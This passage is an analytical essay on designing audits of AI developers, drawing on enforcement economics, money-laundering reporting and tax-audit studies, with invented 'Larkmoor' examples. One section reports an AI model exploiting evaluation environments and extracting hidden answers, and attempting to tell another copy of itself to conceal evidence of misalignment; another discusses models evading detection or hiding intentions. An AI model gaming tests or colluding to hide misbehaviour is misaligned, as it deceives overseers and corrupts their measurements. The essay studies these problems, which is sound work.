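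Compliance is also often a matter of degree. Suppose Larkmoor's limit applied to the model's underlying success rate, which must stay below 20%, and the auditor flags any score of 20 or more out of 100. A model with a true rate of 19% complies, but it would score 20 or more by chance about 44% of the time (if the tasks are equally hard and independent). At a true rate of 14% the chance falls to about 6%, and at 10% to about 0.2%. A developer can therefore avoid most mistaken flags by staying well below the limit. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, warn that mistakes may lead people to spend too much on precautions for this reason. A little too much precaution may be welcome when capabilities are dangerous. But a developer can also get a safety margin by gaming the test, and if that is easier than lowering the true rate, a noisy threshold gives honest developers a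 reason to start gaming.

### Experiments with wrongful fines

Rizzolli and Stanca tested the theory on 192 students in Milan. Each student had €10 and decided whether to take another €10 from a partner. A thief who was caught kept the money but paid a €10 fine, so with perfect enforcement a thief gained nothing. The researchers then introduced errors in enforcement and told the students the error rates. In the first study, 48 students made a series of these decisions under different rates.

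| Thieves who escape the fine | Honest students who pay it | Students who stole |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 29.2% |
| Half | None | 81.3% |
| None | Half | 86.5% |
| A quarter | A quarter | 77.1% |

In the last three rows, *s* − *f* is 0.5, and a student ends up €5 better off on average by stealing than by being honest. The theory predicts that theft will rise by the same amount in all three, and the actual increases were fairly similar. Fining honest students led to about as much theft as letting thieves go.

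Wrongful fines did seem slightly worse, and a second study, in which 144 other students made one decision each, showed a clearer difference. When half the thieves escaped, 75.0% of students stole, compared with 91.7% when half the honest students were fined. Rizzolli and Stanca explained this by the sums at stake rather than by any special resentment of unjust punishment. Most people care more about their first €10 than their second. If honest students may be fined, honesty risks leaving a student with nothing, whereas theft guarantees €10. If thieves may escape, honesty guarantees €10 and theft offers a chance of €20. When the researchers changed the starting sums so that the thief was the one gambling between €0 and €10, the pattern reversed, with 94.4% stealing when thieves might escape and 77.8% when honest students might be fined.

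*In dubio pro reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014) draws on risk aversion and several findings in behavioural economics to argue that wrongful convictions generally weaken deterrence more than wrongful acquittals do. How far this applies to AI developers probably depends on their size. A very large company can absorb an undeserved penalty. A start-up that could fail after one bad headline is more like the student who might go home with nothing, and mistaken flags would weaken its incentive to be honest more. The experiments support the predicted direction of the effect but give little evidence of its size, since error rates of 50% are extreme and the stakes were the price of a lunch.

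### How hard to audit when audits make mistakes

An auditor can also raise *s* and *f* together by auditing more intensively, which means running more checks of the same quality. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, whose loan applicants could earn a credential or fake an asset report, also study lender audits that sometimes wrongly flag honest people. They assume that an audit of intensity *p* catches a faker with probability *p* and wrongly flags a qualified applicant with probability α*p*, where α is less than 1.

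Suppose that half the applicants are qualified and the rest have no honest way to qualify. Faking costs 0.2, approval is worth 1, and a flag is worth −1. Let α be 0.6, which makes this a rather poor audit. Faking stops being worthwhile when *p* reaches 0.4. Just below that point, the lender makes the right decision about 58% of applicants. At 0.4 all the fakers stop, and the figure jumps to 88%. Above 0.4 no fakers are left to deter, so more auditing only adds wrongful flags, and at 0.8 the figure is down to 76%. Beyond about 0.83 the qualified applicants stop applying, because the risk of a wrongful flag outweighs the value of a loan. The figure then falls to 50%, because none of the qualified half get loans.

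Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that accuracy peaks at the intensity that just deters faking, provided that deterrence is worth more than not auditing. Welfare peaks there too, under a similar condition. In a simulation with a more varied population, accuracy and welfare still each rose to a single peak and then fell. The lender preferred a higher intensity than the one that maximised welfare, because false accusations did not harm it.

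In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, mistaken flags hurt honest applicants but do not weaken deterrence, which seems to contradict Png. The results differ because the cheats have different alternatives. Fakers in the model cannot qualify, so their alternative is not to apply, in which case they are never flagged. Larkmoor's alternative is to make an honest claim, which would be audited and might be flagged by mistake. Both kinds of developer could exist. One that cannot meet a standard at any tolerable cost would choose between cheating and leaving the scheme, and the false-positive rate would not affect its choice. For a developer that could meet the standard, mistaken flags lower the reward for doing so.

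Wrongful flags also change Becker's case for large penalties and few checks. In the example, 0.4 × 2 deters fakers, and so does 0.1 × 8, where the 2 and the 8 are what a flagged applicant loses compared with approval. The lender prefers the second combination because it pays for fewer checks and loses fewer good customers. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a lender that bears none of the harm of false accusations will always choose the largest penalty the law allows.

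A planner who counts that harm may choose differently. Suppose that a full unit of detection costs 0.3 and that the harm to a wrongly flagged applicant is half the square of the penalty, so a penalty four times as large does sixteen times the harm. The severe combination wrongly flags 3% of all applicants and the mild one 12%, but the severe one does more total harm, 0.96 compared with 0.24. Under these assumptions, the planner's best choice is a penalty of 2 and a detection rate of 0.4. The best penalty doesn't depend on how much people gain by cheating. If fakes became free, the planner would keep the penalty at 2 and raise detection to 0.5.

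In AI audits, the lender's counterpart would be any body that pays for inspections but not for the damage a mistaken finding does to a developer. Such a body should not choose the penalty and the inspection rate alone. Harm rising with the square of the penalty is an assumption, but it seems reasonable that a penalty large enough to sink a company does more than twice the harm of one half its size.

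### Reporting everything

In many schemes, the party that raises flags can be punished for missing something. Banks are the best-studied case. US banks must send the government a suspicious activity report when they suspect a customer of laundering money. The government can fine a bank for not reporting a transaction that turns out to be criminal, but not for reporting an innocent customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) showed how heavy fines for failing to report can make the reports worthless.

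In his model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it a signal that is either high (suspicious) or low. The bank then decides whether to file a report. The government sees only whether there is a report, not the signal, and decides how hard to investigate.

Suppose that 10% of transactions are money laundering and that the signal is right 90% of the time. A transaction with a high signal then has a 50% chance of being laundering, and one with a low signal has a 1.2% chance. If the bank reports only high signals, the government will want to concentrate on the reported transactions. If it investigates hard enough to uncover the truth about 82% of those and 2% of the rest, it catches 74% of all laundering.

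The bank is tempted to report the low signals too. If it doesn't report one, the chance that the transaction is criminal and the government finds out is 1.2% × 2%, or about 1 in 4,100. If filing a report costs the bank 1, staying silent is cheaper as long as the fine is below about 4,100. If the fine is higher, the bank reports every transaction. The government then can't tell where to look, so it has to spread its effort evenly. With the same costs and benefits, it catches only 16% of the laundering, exactly as much as if the bank had reported nothing.

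Fines can also be too small. In this example, if monitoring also costs 1, the bank needs to face a fine of at least about 660 before it will monitor and report as the government wants, so any fine between 660 and 4,100 works. (The formulas are Takáts's and the numbers are invented.) The range shrinks as reports become cheaper to file. If filing costs very little compared with monitoring, no fine works, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor will also make it report everything. So Takáts recommends charging banks a fee for each report, which the government could pay back to the industry in some other form. He also suggests lowering fines, or temporarily exempting banks with good reporting records.

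Takáts found American data that fit the model. Fines and restitution for money laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999, then declined, although estimates of the amount of laundering stayed about the same. The agency that receives the reports complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions whether or not they were suspicious. The data are a short series of national totals, and prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons.

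Better evidence from Italy points the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reporting before and after on-site inspections with reporting by banks that had none. Inspected banks filed more reports afterwards, especially if the authorities intervened after the inspection, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. Both findings can be true, because in Takáts's model more pressure improves reporting up to a point, and the Italian banks may not have reached it. An inspector who reads a bank's files might also notice useless reports, which a fine for failing to report does nothing to discourage.

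No comparable data exist for AI. But a law that punished developers for failing to report incidents, but not for reporting trivial ones, would put them in the bank's position. An auditor is in a similar position if people will blame it for missing a catastrophe but not for raising false alarms, and it can protect itself by flagging almost every model. Reports may also be cheap for developers to produce, since much of the material is already in computer logs, and by Takáts's reasoning that makes over-reporting harder to prevent.

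### When a missed violation could be catastrophic

The best argument for a low threshold is that one missed violation can do more harm than hundreds of mistaken flags. In the first table, lowering the threshold from five to three caught one more violation and added 198 mistaken flags. If the number of violations stays the same, this is worth doing when a missed violation does more than 198 times as much harm as a mistaken flag. If a mistaken flag costs a developer $10 million in delay, a missed violation would have to cost more than about $2 billion. A model that helped someone start an epidemic could easily do more damage than that. Lowering the threshold to one would catch another half a violation and add 297 mistaken flags, so a missed violation would have to do about 600 times as much harm as a mistaken flag, which isn't absurd for the worst risks.

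But the number of violations may change. Suppose ten of the 1,000 developers stand to gain so much from cheating that they always do it, and the other 990 are in Larkmoor's position. With the threshold at five, the 990 comply and the auditor misses two of the ten violations. With the threshold at one and the penalty still attached to the flag, all 1,000 cheat, and the auditor flags 950 and misses 50. Lowering the threshold to avoid misses would therefore produce 25 times as many.

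The argument for low thresholds is strongest when a flag leads to precautions rather than punishment. AI developers already apply low thresholds to themselves. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, against theft of the model and its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but said it could no longer rule this out. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could help a novice do severe harm.

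"Cannot rule out" is a very low threshold, because it flags a model unless there is good evidence that the model is safe. The false-positive rate may be high, but a mistaken flag leads to some unnecessary security and some refused requests from legitimate biologists, which are modest harms compared with a small chance of mass death. A flag is also not an accusation of misconduct, so a mistaken one does not punish honest developers as a mistaken finding of a false claim would.

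Some of the earlier problems come back if developers use the phrase too freely. If every new model gets the same label, outsiders can no longer use it to identify the worrying ones, as with the bank that reported every transaction. Developers also have less reason to remove dangerous knowledge from a model if they will have to apply the expensive safeguards anyway. And developers must decide for themselves how much doubt is enough, which they would not have to do with a numerical threshold.

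In Takáts's model, the largest fine that keeps a bank's reports useful gets smaller as laundering becomes more harmful. Greater harm gives the government more reason to investigate, including transactions that nobody reported, so a bank that stays silent is more likely to be found out. In the example, if the harm from laundering rises by a fifth, the limit on the fine falls from about 4,100 to about 3,400. A fine of 4,000 that used to work would now lead the bank to report everything. Takáts thinks the United States made a mistake of this kind when it responded to the attacks of September 2001 by raising fines in the Patriot Act.

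## Deciding what happens after a flag

In Takáts's model, excessive fines make flags useless. A flag can also reward the conduct it targets if the developer benefits from the flag and follow-up is too weak to outweigh that benefit.

Call this side benefit *b*, and suppose that Larkmoor keeps it whatever the follow-up finds. If Larkmoor cheats, the auditor flags it with probability *s*, so it expects to gain *sb* from the flag and lose *s* × *c1* × *F* through follow-up. If it is honest, it expects to gain *fb* and lose *f* × *c0* × *F*. The flag therefore adds to the incentive to cheat when

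(*s* − *f*)*b* > (*s* × *c1* − *f* × *c0*)*F*.

This comparison follows from the terms defined earlier. It is not a published theorem, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose *s* is 0.8, *f* is 0.1, the penalty is 10, the side benefit is 2, and follow-up never upholds a mistaken flag. The left side is then 1.4. If follow-up upholds one correct flag in ten, the right side is 0.8, and the flag gives Larkmoor an extra reason to cheat. If it upholds three in ten, the right side is 2.4, and the flag discourages cheating. The two sides are equal when *c1*, the share of correct flags upheld, is 17.5%.

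Larkmoor also gains the original 4 from the false claim. To deter the claim altogether, follow-up would have to uphold 67.5% of correct flags, compared with 50% if the flag brought no benefit.

When follow-up is weak, a better detector increases the incentive to cheat. If the auditor starts flagging every violation but still upholds only one correct flag in ten, the flag's net contribution to that incentive rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If it upholds three in ten, the same improvement strengthens deterrence. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore make sure follow-up works before paying for more sensitive detection.

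Removing *b* may be easier than either, since it sometimes only requires changing a scoring rule. Some possible sources of *b* are supported by evidence, mostly from outside AI, and others are conjecture.

### Dropping flagged results from a score

An AI system takes a test of ten tasks and can solve three of them honestly. It cheats on five of the others, say by finding a file that contains the answers, and fails the last two. The auditor catches all five cheats and discards those tasks as invalid, which leaves three passes out of five, or 60%. An honest attempt at all ten would have scored 30%, so cheating doubled the score despite perfect detection.

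| How the auditor treats a flagged run | Score if it catches all five cheats | Score if it catches four |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 30% | 40% |
| Discards it | 60% | 67% |
| As a success | 80% | 80% |

Discarding runs in which a system cheated can inflate the system's score. A system gains most by cheating on tasks it can't do, so the discarded runs would otherwise have been failures. Discarding looks fair because a spoiled run shows little about honest ability, and it would do no harm if the spoiled runs were a random sample, as they might be after a server crash.

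The remedy is to count confirmed cheating as failure. Cheating then gains nothing if the auditor catches every case. If the auditor misses one cheat in five, the score is 40%, still ten points above an honest attempt. The auditor could cancel that gain by deducting a quarter of a task for each cheat it catches. Under either rule, an honest system would lose marks whenever the auditor wrongly concluded that it had cheated, so the auditor should confirm cheating before penalising it.

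METR ran into this problem in June 2026 while trying to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same software. The table gives METR's estimate under each way of treating those runs.

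| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. Discarding the cheats left it with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art.

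Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated gives an estimate six times as high as counting them as failures. A developer that wanted a high score, and knew that its evaluator discarded such attempts, would therefore have little reason to train its model not to cheat. The figures do not show that OpenAI trained the model to cheat or tried to exploit METR's scoring, and OpenAI itself told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved. METR also thinks that its own prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

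Developers want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, and counting cheats as failures helps lower it. METR's lowest figure is also its most reassuring. But a model that breaks out of a test has, if anything, shown some skill at breaking out. So when Larkmoor's auditor compares break-in scores with the danger threshold, it should close the loophole and run the task again, treating the cheated run as a possible success until then. For both kinds of test, the auditor should choose the rule before it sees any results, because afterwards everyone will know which rule favours whom.

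### Second attempts, hints and other favours

A retest gives a developer another chance to pass by luck. Suppose Larkmoor's model has a true success rate of 22% on break-ins and passes if it completes fewer than 20 out of 100. It should fail, but if the tasks are independent and equally hard, it will pass by chance about 28% of the time. Allowing one retest after a failure raises the chance of passing at least once to about 48%, and allowing two raises it to about 62%. If the auditor instead pools the results of the first two rounds and requires fewer than 40 successes out of 200, the chance falls to about 22%.

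Larkmoor can also improve its odds with a narrow patch. If the auditor shares the seven tasks that led to the flag, Larkmoor can train the model to fail just those seven, and a retest on the same tasks would find nothing wrong. The auditor can address this by retesting with tasks of the same kind that Larkmoor has never seen. New tasks are expensive to write and may turn out easier or harder than the old ones, so an auditor would do well to write 200 at the start, choose 100 at random for the first round, and save the rest for a retest. How often AI developers patch narrowly in response to outside findings is unknown, so this source of *b* is conjecture.

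Flags also reveal information about the detector. A developer that submits several versions of a model and sees which ones the auditor flags can work out roughly where the threshold is. Some evidence from tax suggests that companies learn from enforcement in this way. *The Impact of Legal Enforcement* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2013) analysed US corporate tax records from 1996 to 2009, including about 250,000 observations connected to an audit. Firms seemed to become less aggressive about tax after their first audit, but more aggressive after audits that raised their tax bills. The paper interprets this as a sign that firms were learning how large the penalties were. Firms also seemed somewhat able to anticipate their next audit.

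In AI, both the company and the model may learn about the detector. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer bad tendencies, since that model might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI has already reported incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its chain of thought, because such training pressures a model to hide its intentions.

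Whatever detector it uses, an auditor can describe a fault without revealing the rule used to detect it, and can ask the developer not to train on the flags. But a developer can't contest a finding without seeing the evidence, so secrecy would make mistaken findings harder to overturn. As a compromise, the auditor could show the full evidence to an independent reviewer when a developer appeals.

A flag might also benefit a developer if the auditor's engineers then help to fix its safeguards, or if a regulator extends its deadline. If only flagged developers get this treatment, one that is slightly short of the standard may prefer a flag to doing the work itself. This too is conjecture, but a simple remedy would be to offer the help to any developer that asks before the audit and to bar developers from releasing the model during the extra time.

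The publicity from a flag is harder to deal with, because investors and customers can take a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking as a sign that it is very capable. It is pure conjecture that any developer has sought a danger flag for this reason. An auditor could reduce the temptation by publishing only whether the model crossed the threshold and not its score, but outsiders would then learn less about the danger. Requiring costly safeguards for every model that crosses the threshold would counter the flag's advertising value without withholding any information.

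### When there are more flags than investigators

The confirmation rate depends partly on the number of flags, because the auditor has limited staff to investigate them. At a base rate of 1%, Larkmoor's auditor raised 107 flags per 1,000 claims with the threshold at five abandoned tasks, and 306 with the threshold at three. Suppose it can investigate only 43 flags per 1,000 claims and chooses them at random. Suppose also that it upholds three-quarters of the correct flags it investigates and none of the mistaken ones. It then investigates 40% of flags with the threshold at five, which makes *c1* 0.3, but only 14% with the threshold at three, which lowers *c1* to about 0.11.

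If the penalty is 10 and the side benefit is 2, as before, the flag discourages cheating at the higher threshold, where the deterrent outweighs the incentive by 2.4 to 1.4. At the lower threshold, the incentive outweighs the deterrent by 1.2 to 0.95, so the flag encourages cheating. The stricter threshold has this effect because there are too few investigators. Each developer that cheats in response adds to the queue and further reduces the chance of an investigation.

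*The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) analyses this kind of feedback in crime. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (Kleiman, 2009) explains it with two people, Al and Bob. Each can comply with a rule at a cost of $10 or violate it and risk a $15 penalty. The enforcer catches every violation but can punish only one person per round, so if both violate, each has a 50% chance of being punished.

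Al decides first. If he violates, Bob can comply for $10 or also violate and pay $7.50 on average, so Bob violates. Al can predict this, so he expects violating to cost him $7.50 too, and he violates. Every round therefore has two violations and one punishment. If the enforcer could punish two people, both would comply and it would never have to punish anyone.

The enforcer can get the same result without more capacity by announcing that it will punish Al first if both violate. Al now faces a certain $15 penalty for violating, so he complies. This leaves the enforcer free to punish Bob, so Bob complies too. In theory this works for a list of any length, because nobody wants to be the first violator on it. Kleiman cites two American programmes, HOPE in probation and High Point's crackdown on drug markets, as signs that the principle is workable.

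The example leaves out mistaken flags, which weaken the chain. Suppose each honest person has a 10% chance of being flagged by mistake, and clearing that flag uses up the only investigation. The second person on the list then has a 90% chance of facing the $15 penalty, or $13.50 on average, and still complies. The fourth faces about $10.90 on average and also complies, but the fifth faces $9.84, which is less than the cost of complying, and violates. The number of people a small staff can deter with a priority list therefore depends on how accurate the flags are.

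Frontier AI has few large developers, so it seems practical for an auditor to say in advance that it will investigate flags in order of how much harm a real violation would do. The auditor could also borrow extra staff, because in Kleiman and Kilmer's model a temporary increase in capacity can have a lasting effect if it brings everyone into compliance.

Real enforcers do run out of capacity. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) reports that local tax teams in the UK never audited about a third of the taxpayers on the lists they received, mostly for lack of resources. An outsider cannot easily detect this problem from the number of penalties. *When Brute Force Fails*, a research report to the US Department of Justice, argues that little punishment may actually be imposed under either very severe or very lenient policies, because severe threats deter people and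 lenient policies punish them lightly. If an AI auditor upholds few findings, developers may be complying out of fear, or they may have stopped taking the auditor seriously.

### When scrutiny depends on what developers report

Auditors who are short of time tend to test the hazards a developer has reported. If Larkmoor's safety report lists four hazards, the auditor will probably test those four. Each test could produce an awkward result, so Larkmoor might be better off listing no hazards.

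*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this incentive in language models that explain their own answers. A model answers a question and then scores each part of the input from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the answer. In one example, the question is which of two candidates an employer is more likely to hire. An auditor can check the explanation by changing one detail at a time. If the answer stays the same when a candidate's race and sex change, but flips when the job no longer requires punctuality, then punctuality mattered and race and sex did not.

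Each check takes several trials, so the auditor can't check everything and might check only the factors that the model reports as important. The model can then avoid losing any points by reporting 0 for every factor, because the auditor checks nothing. An accurate report can lose points, because the penalty is the square of the gap between the reported score and the result of the check. Suppose a factor changes the answer half the time and the model correctly reports 0.5. The answer can't change in exactly half of three trials, so the model loses 0.083 points on average.

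Zhang and colleagues proved that truthful reporting isn't the only best strategy under this rule when at least two factors have an uncertain influence. They then simulated a perfectly rational model on 4,000 cases, and it reported 36.9% of factors as having no influence when they did have some. Adding a bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checked did not help, because the model then exaggerated the influence of factors that had none.

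The remedy is a minimum audit rate that does not depend on the report. If the chance of a check is the same whatever the model reports, truthful reporting is provably the best strategy. Not every check has to be independent of the report, however. In the simulation, reserving 10% of the existing checks for factors chosen without regard to the report raised truthful reporting to about 98%. For this mixed rule, the theorem shows only that truthful reporting is better than reporting nothing when the reserve is above some minimum. The evidence that it is also better than partial distortion comes from the simulation.

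Five commercial language models followed the incentives closely when the researchers showed them a table of the payoffs, but responded much less when the researchers described only the audit rule. These results are not evidence about AI companies, but a company can work out the payoffs for itself and has more at stake.

For a developer, the equivalent of a reported factor might be a safety incident. Suppose that investigating a disclosed incident costs Larkmoor 2 in staff time and delay, and that a hidden incident costs it 12 if auditors find it, 2 for the investigation and 10 for the penalty. If auditors investigate only what developers disclose, hiding an incident costs Larkmoor nothing. If they also search the records of a fixed share of developers, whatever those developers have reported, Larkmoor no longer gains by hiding an incident once the share reaches one in six. Reducing the cost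 of an investigation lowers the share needed. If it cost Larkmoor only 1, a share of one in eleven would be enough.

Auditors can base their scrutiny on developers' reports without rewarding silence if they look hardest at the least forthcoming reports. *Tax compliance after an audit* (Kasper and Rablen, 2023) describes an experiment in which one version of a tax game audited the 10% of participants who declared the least income. Everyone in a round had the same income, so a low declaration was a sure sign of cheating. A developer that reports few incidents, however, may simply have had few. Auditors could still treat an unusually short report as one reason to look closer, as long as they keep auditing all other developers at a minimum rate.

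### What audited taxpayers did next

Follow-up also affects how a developer behaves after the audit. Frontier AI has had too few repeated audits to study this, but tax researchers have tracked people for years after a tax audit.

The most reliable studies of tax audits use random ones, because tax authorities usually pick people they already suspect. Advani and colleagues used a UK programme covering more than 53,000 tax returns. Audited taxpayers reported more tax for at least five years, and the extra tax was worth 1.5 times what the audits raised directly. The increase came entirely from people whose returns had contained errors, and it occurred whether or not they had paid a penalty.

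Hebous, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*, found much the same in Norway. Norway's tax authority audited a random sample of people who had claimed certain deductions, and about 36% of them had claimed too much. These people reduced their claims by 12% in the first year after the audit and were still claiming 5% less in the fifth. The journal version reports an improvement for six years. Fewer than 1% of the audited taxpayers received a penalty, so many of those who overclaimed had probably made honest mistakes and learned the rules. If AI developers also break some rules by mistake, explaining what they got wrong may improve their compliance more than a fine would.

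US companies responded differently. In *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015) found that corporations gradually became more aggressive about avoiding tax for a few years after an audit, then cut back sharply. This is consistent with companies expecting to be left alone for a while and growing more careful as the next audit approaches. In the researchers' earlier analysis, audited firms went about 3.9 years between audits.

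The type of follow-up matters too. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) compared self-employed Americans who were audited, about 3,000 face to face and 14,000 by post, with similar people who had neither kind of audit. When audits began before the taxpayer filed the next year's return, face-to-face audits raised reported tax by an average of 42% over two years, while postal audits lowered it by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second. A postal audit costs the authority $564 on average and a face-to-face one $6,418, so the authority has a strong incentive to audit by post.

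Superficial follow-up may backfire because it shows people how little the authority can see, but the evidence for this explanation is inconclusive. In a survey that Beer and colleagues cite, most people who had been through a postal audit said they had never been audited. But postal audits that started later, after the taxpayer had filed the next return, raised reported tax by 26% in the following year. Beer and colleagues cannot explain the difference, and these audits were not random.

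### Clearance as a certificate

A developer can benefit when follow-up doesn't uphold a flag. It might advertise that auditors investigated its model and found nothing, which may sound better than never having been flagged. It might also conclude that it can now relax. If Larkmoor gets the benefit of 2 only when follow-up doesn't uphold the flag, the flag in the opening example encourages cheating whenever *c1* is below about 15%, compared with the 17.5% found before.

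Tax research gives little support to the idea that people comply less after an audit clears them. In the UK and Norway, taxpayers whose returns were in order behaved much the same after the audit as before. Two earlier studies, one British and one American, found that cleared taxpayers became less compliant. But Kasper and Rablen point out that Advani and colleagues found no such effect when they applied a different method to a longer version of the British study's data. Some of the cleared Norwegians never knew they had been audited, which would have weakened any response.

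Most cleared taxpayers were presumably honest. A cheat who gets through an audit has learned that auditors can miss things, but tax records can't identify such people because they list them as compliant. Tax records also can't show the commercial value of clearance, since a tax authority doesn't issue a certificate that a taxpayer could show to customers, so any claim about that value for AI developers is conjecture. An auditor can make a certificate less useful to a developer that cheats by stating which version of the model it examined, what it tested and what it could not see, and by setting an expiry date.

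### Why laboratory and field results disagree

Several laboratory experiments found that people cheat more immediately after an audit. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers in the First World War who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a shell was unlikely to land in the same place twice. Advani and colleagues looked for the effect among British taxpayers and did not find it.

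Kasper and Rablen tried to find out why in an experiment with 273 people in Vienna. In each round, participants received an income and decided how much of it to declare. Kasper and Rablen compared three audit rules and measured how the share of income declared changed in the round after an audit.

| Audit rule | Change after an audit |
|---|---|
| A known 10% chance for everyone | −13.2 percentage points |
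| A fixed chance, known only to be between 5% and 15% | −2.8 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| The 10% who declared the least | +19.2 points |

When participants knew that the chance of an audit was 10%, their estimates of the risk fell by 4.3 points after an audit, even though the researchers reminded them of the true figure every round and paid them for accurate guesses. Their beliefs showed a real bomb-crater effect. Under the other two rules, participants learned something from an audit. Those who did not know the exact chance had some reason to raise their estimate of it, and those who had declared the least found out that others were declaring more. People nearly always learn something from audits outside the laboratory, which helps to explain why those audits usually improve compliance.

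Much of the fall under the known 10% chance was an artefact. Someone who declared all of their income before an audit cannot declare more afterwards, so their declarations can only stay the same or fall. There are many such people in laboratory experiments, because participants often declare everything or nothing. When Kasper and Rablen excluded the observations that this could distort, the 13.2-point fall became a 7.3-point rise. In a separate experiment, *Does the Bomb-crater Effect Really Exist?* (Kasper and Alm, 2022) compared audited participants with unaudited ones and found no bomb-crater effect. Declarations varied a lot from round to round whether or not there had been an audit.

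The corporate results are harder to reconcile with the rest. The audits were not random, and DeBacker and colleagues measured aggressiveness by the share of earnings that a company paid in tax, which can fall for legal reasons. But companies may also learn different things from an audit than individuals do. In the British study, individuals reported more because the authority now knew their income and could spot a later discrepancy. A large company with a tax department may learn more about the auditor than the auditor learns about the company. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018) found that random audits of individual Americans also had less effect on sophisticated taxpayers.

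AI developers probably resemble the corporations more than the individuals. They have expert staff, deal with the same few auditors repeatedly, and can usually see the next audit coming. What an auditor learns about them may also go out of date quickly. In the British data, the effect of an audit faded fastest for the least stable kinds of income, because last year's figure was a poor guide to this year's. The effect is likely to fade quickly for AI models that change every few months too. An auditor could slow the fading by keeping its test results and its access to the developer's records after the audit ends, so that it can compare the next model with the last. It could also return unannounced, because a developer with a fixed annual audit would be right to expect several months without one, unlike the Vienna volunteers, who wrongly thought that one audit made another less likely in the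 next round.

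## Choosing what to inspect, when, and what to disclose

An auditor who returns unannounced still has to decide what to look at. A frontier model might help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon, or it might deceive the people running it, and few auditors have the staff to examine all these risks closely. A developer that can predict which risks the auditor won't examine has little reason to spend money on them. It can also take advantage of knowing which months the auditor won't be watching or what the tests contain.

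### Watching some harms more closely than others

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied a version of this problem among employees. They asked why many employers pay a fixed wage when economic theory seemed to recommend paying for results. They argued that most jobs combine several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If a school pays teachers for exam results, teachers will spend more time on exam practice and less on encouraging curiosity, so a stronger reward for the measured task can leave the employer worse off. When an important task can't be measured at all, a fixed wage may be best, as long as employees on a fixed wage still put some effort into every task.

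Suppose Larkmoor, an AI developer, has five safety engineers working on cyberattacks and five on deception, and its auditor begins to penalise only failures on cyberattacks. Larkmoor might move three engineers from deception to cyberattacks, which would improve its audit record but cut work on deception by more than half. If it could easily hire three more engineers, it would not need to move anyone. The multitask problem is therefore worst when effort is scarce, and experienced AI safety staff are probably in short supply.

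Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, model an auditor that has to divide its attention among several harms. The auditor sees only summary statistics, such as a failure rate for each category, with random noise added to protect the people whose records were used. This technique, called differential privacy, has a fixed budget, so making one statistic more accurate makes the others noisier. The auditor also has a fixed amount of staff time for follow-up. It announces how it will divide the privacy budget and staff time, and the developer then decides how much to spend on reducing each harm. The developer cares only about its costs and the harm that the auditor is likely to act on.

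Their worked example has three harms, each of size 1 before the developer does anything. The first matters three times as much to society as either of the others. The auditor can treat all three equally, or give the first harm 60% of the follow-up time and 80% of the privacy budget.

| | Equal scrutiny | Scrutiny moved to the first harm |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining harm, first category | 0.838 | 0.687 |
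| Remaining harm, each other category | 0.838 | 0.952 |
| Total remaining harm, weighted by importance | 4.191 | 3.966 |
| Observability gap | 3.308 | 2.742 |

Burnat and Davidson calculate the observability gap by multiplying the harm that remains in each category by the category's importance and by 1 minus an observability score, then adding up the results. The score is the category's share of follow-up time multiplied by a measure, from 0 to 1, of how informative its statistic is. The gap is useful only for comparing one audit plan with another. Spending a third of the staff time on a category doesn't give a one-in-three chance of detecting its harm, so a gap of 2.742 doesn't mean that 2.742 units of harm go unnoticed.

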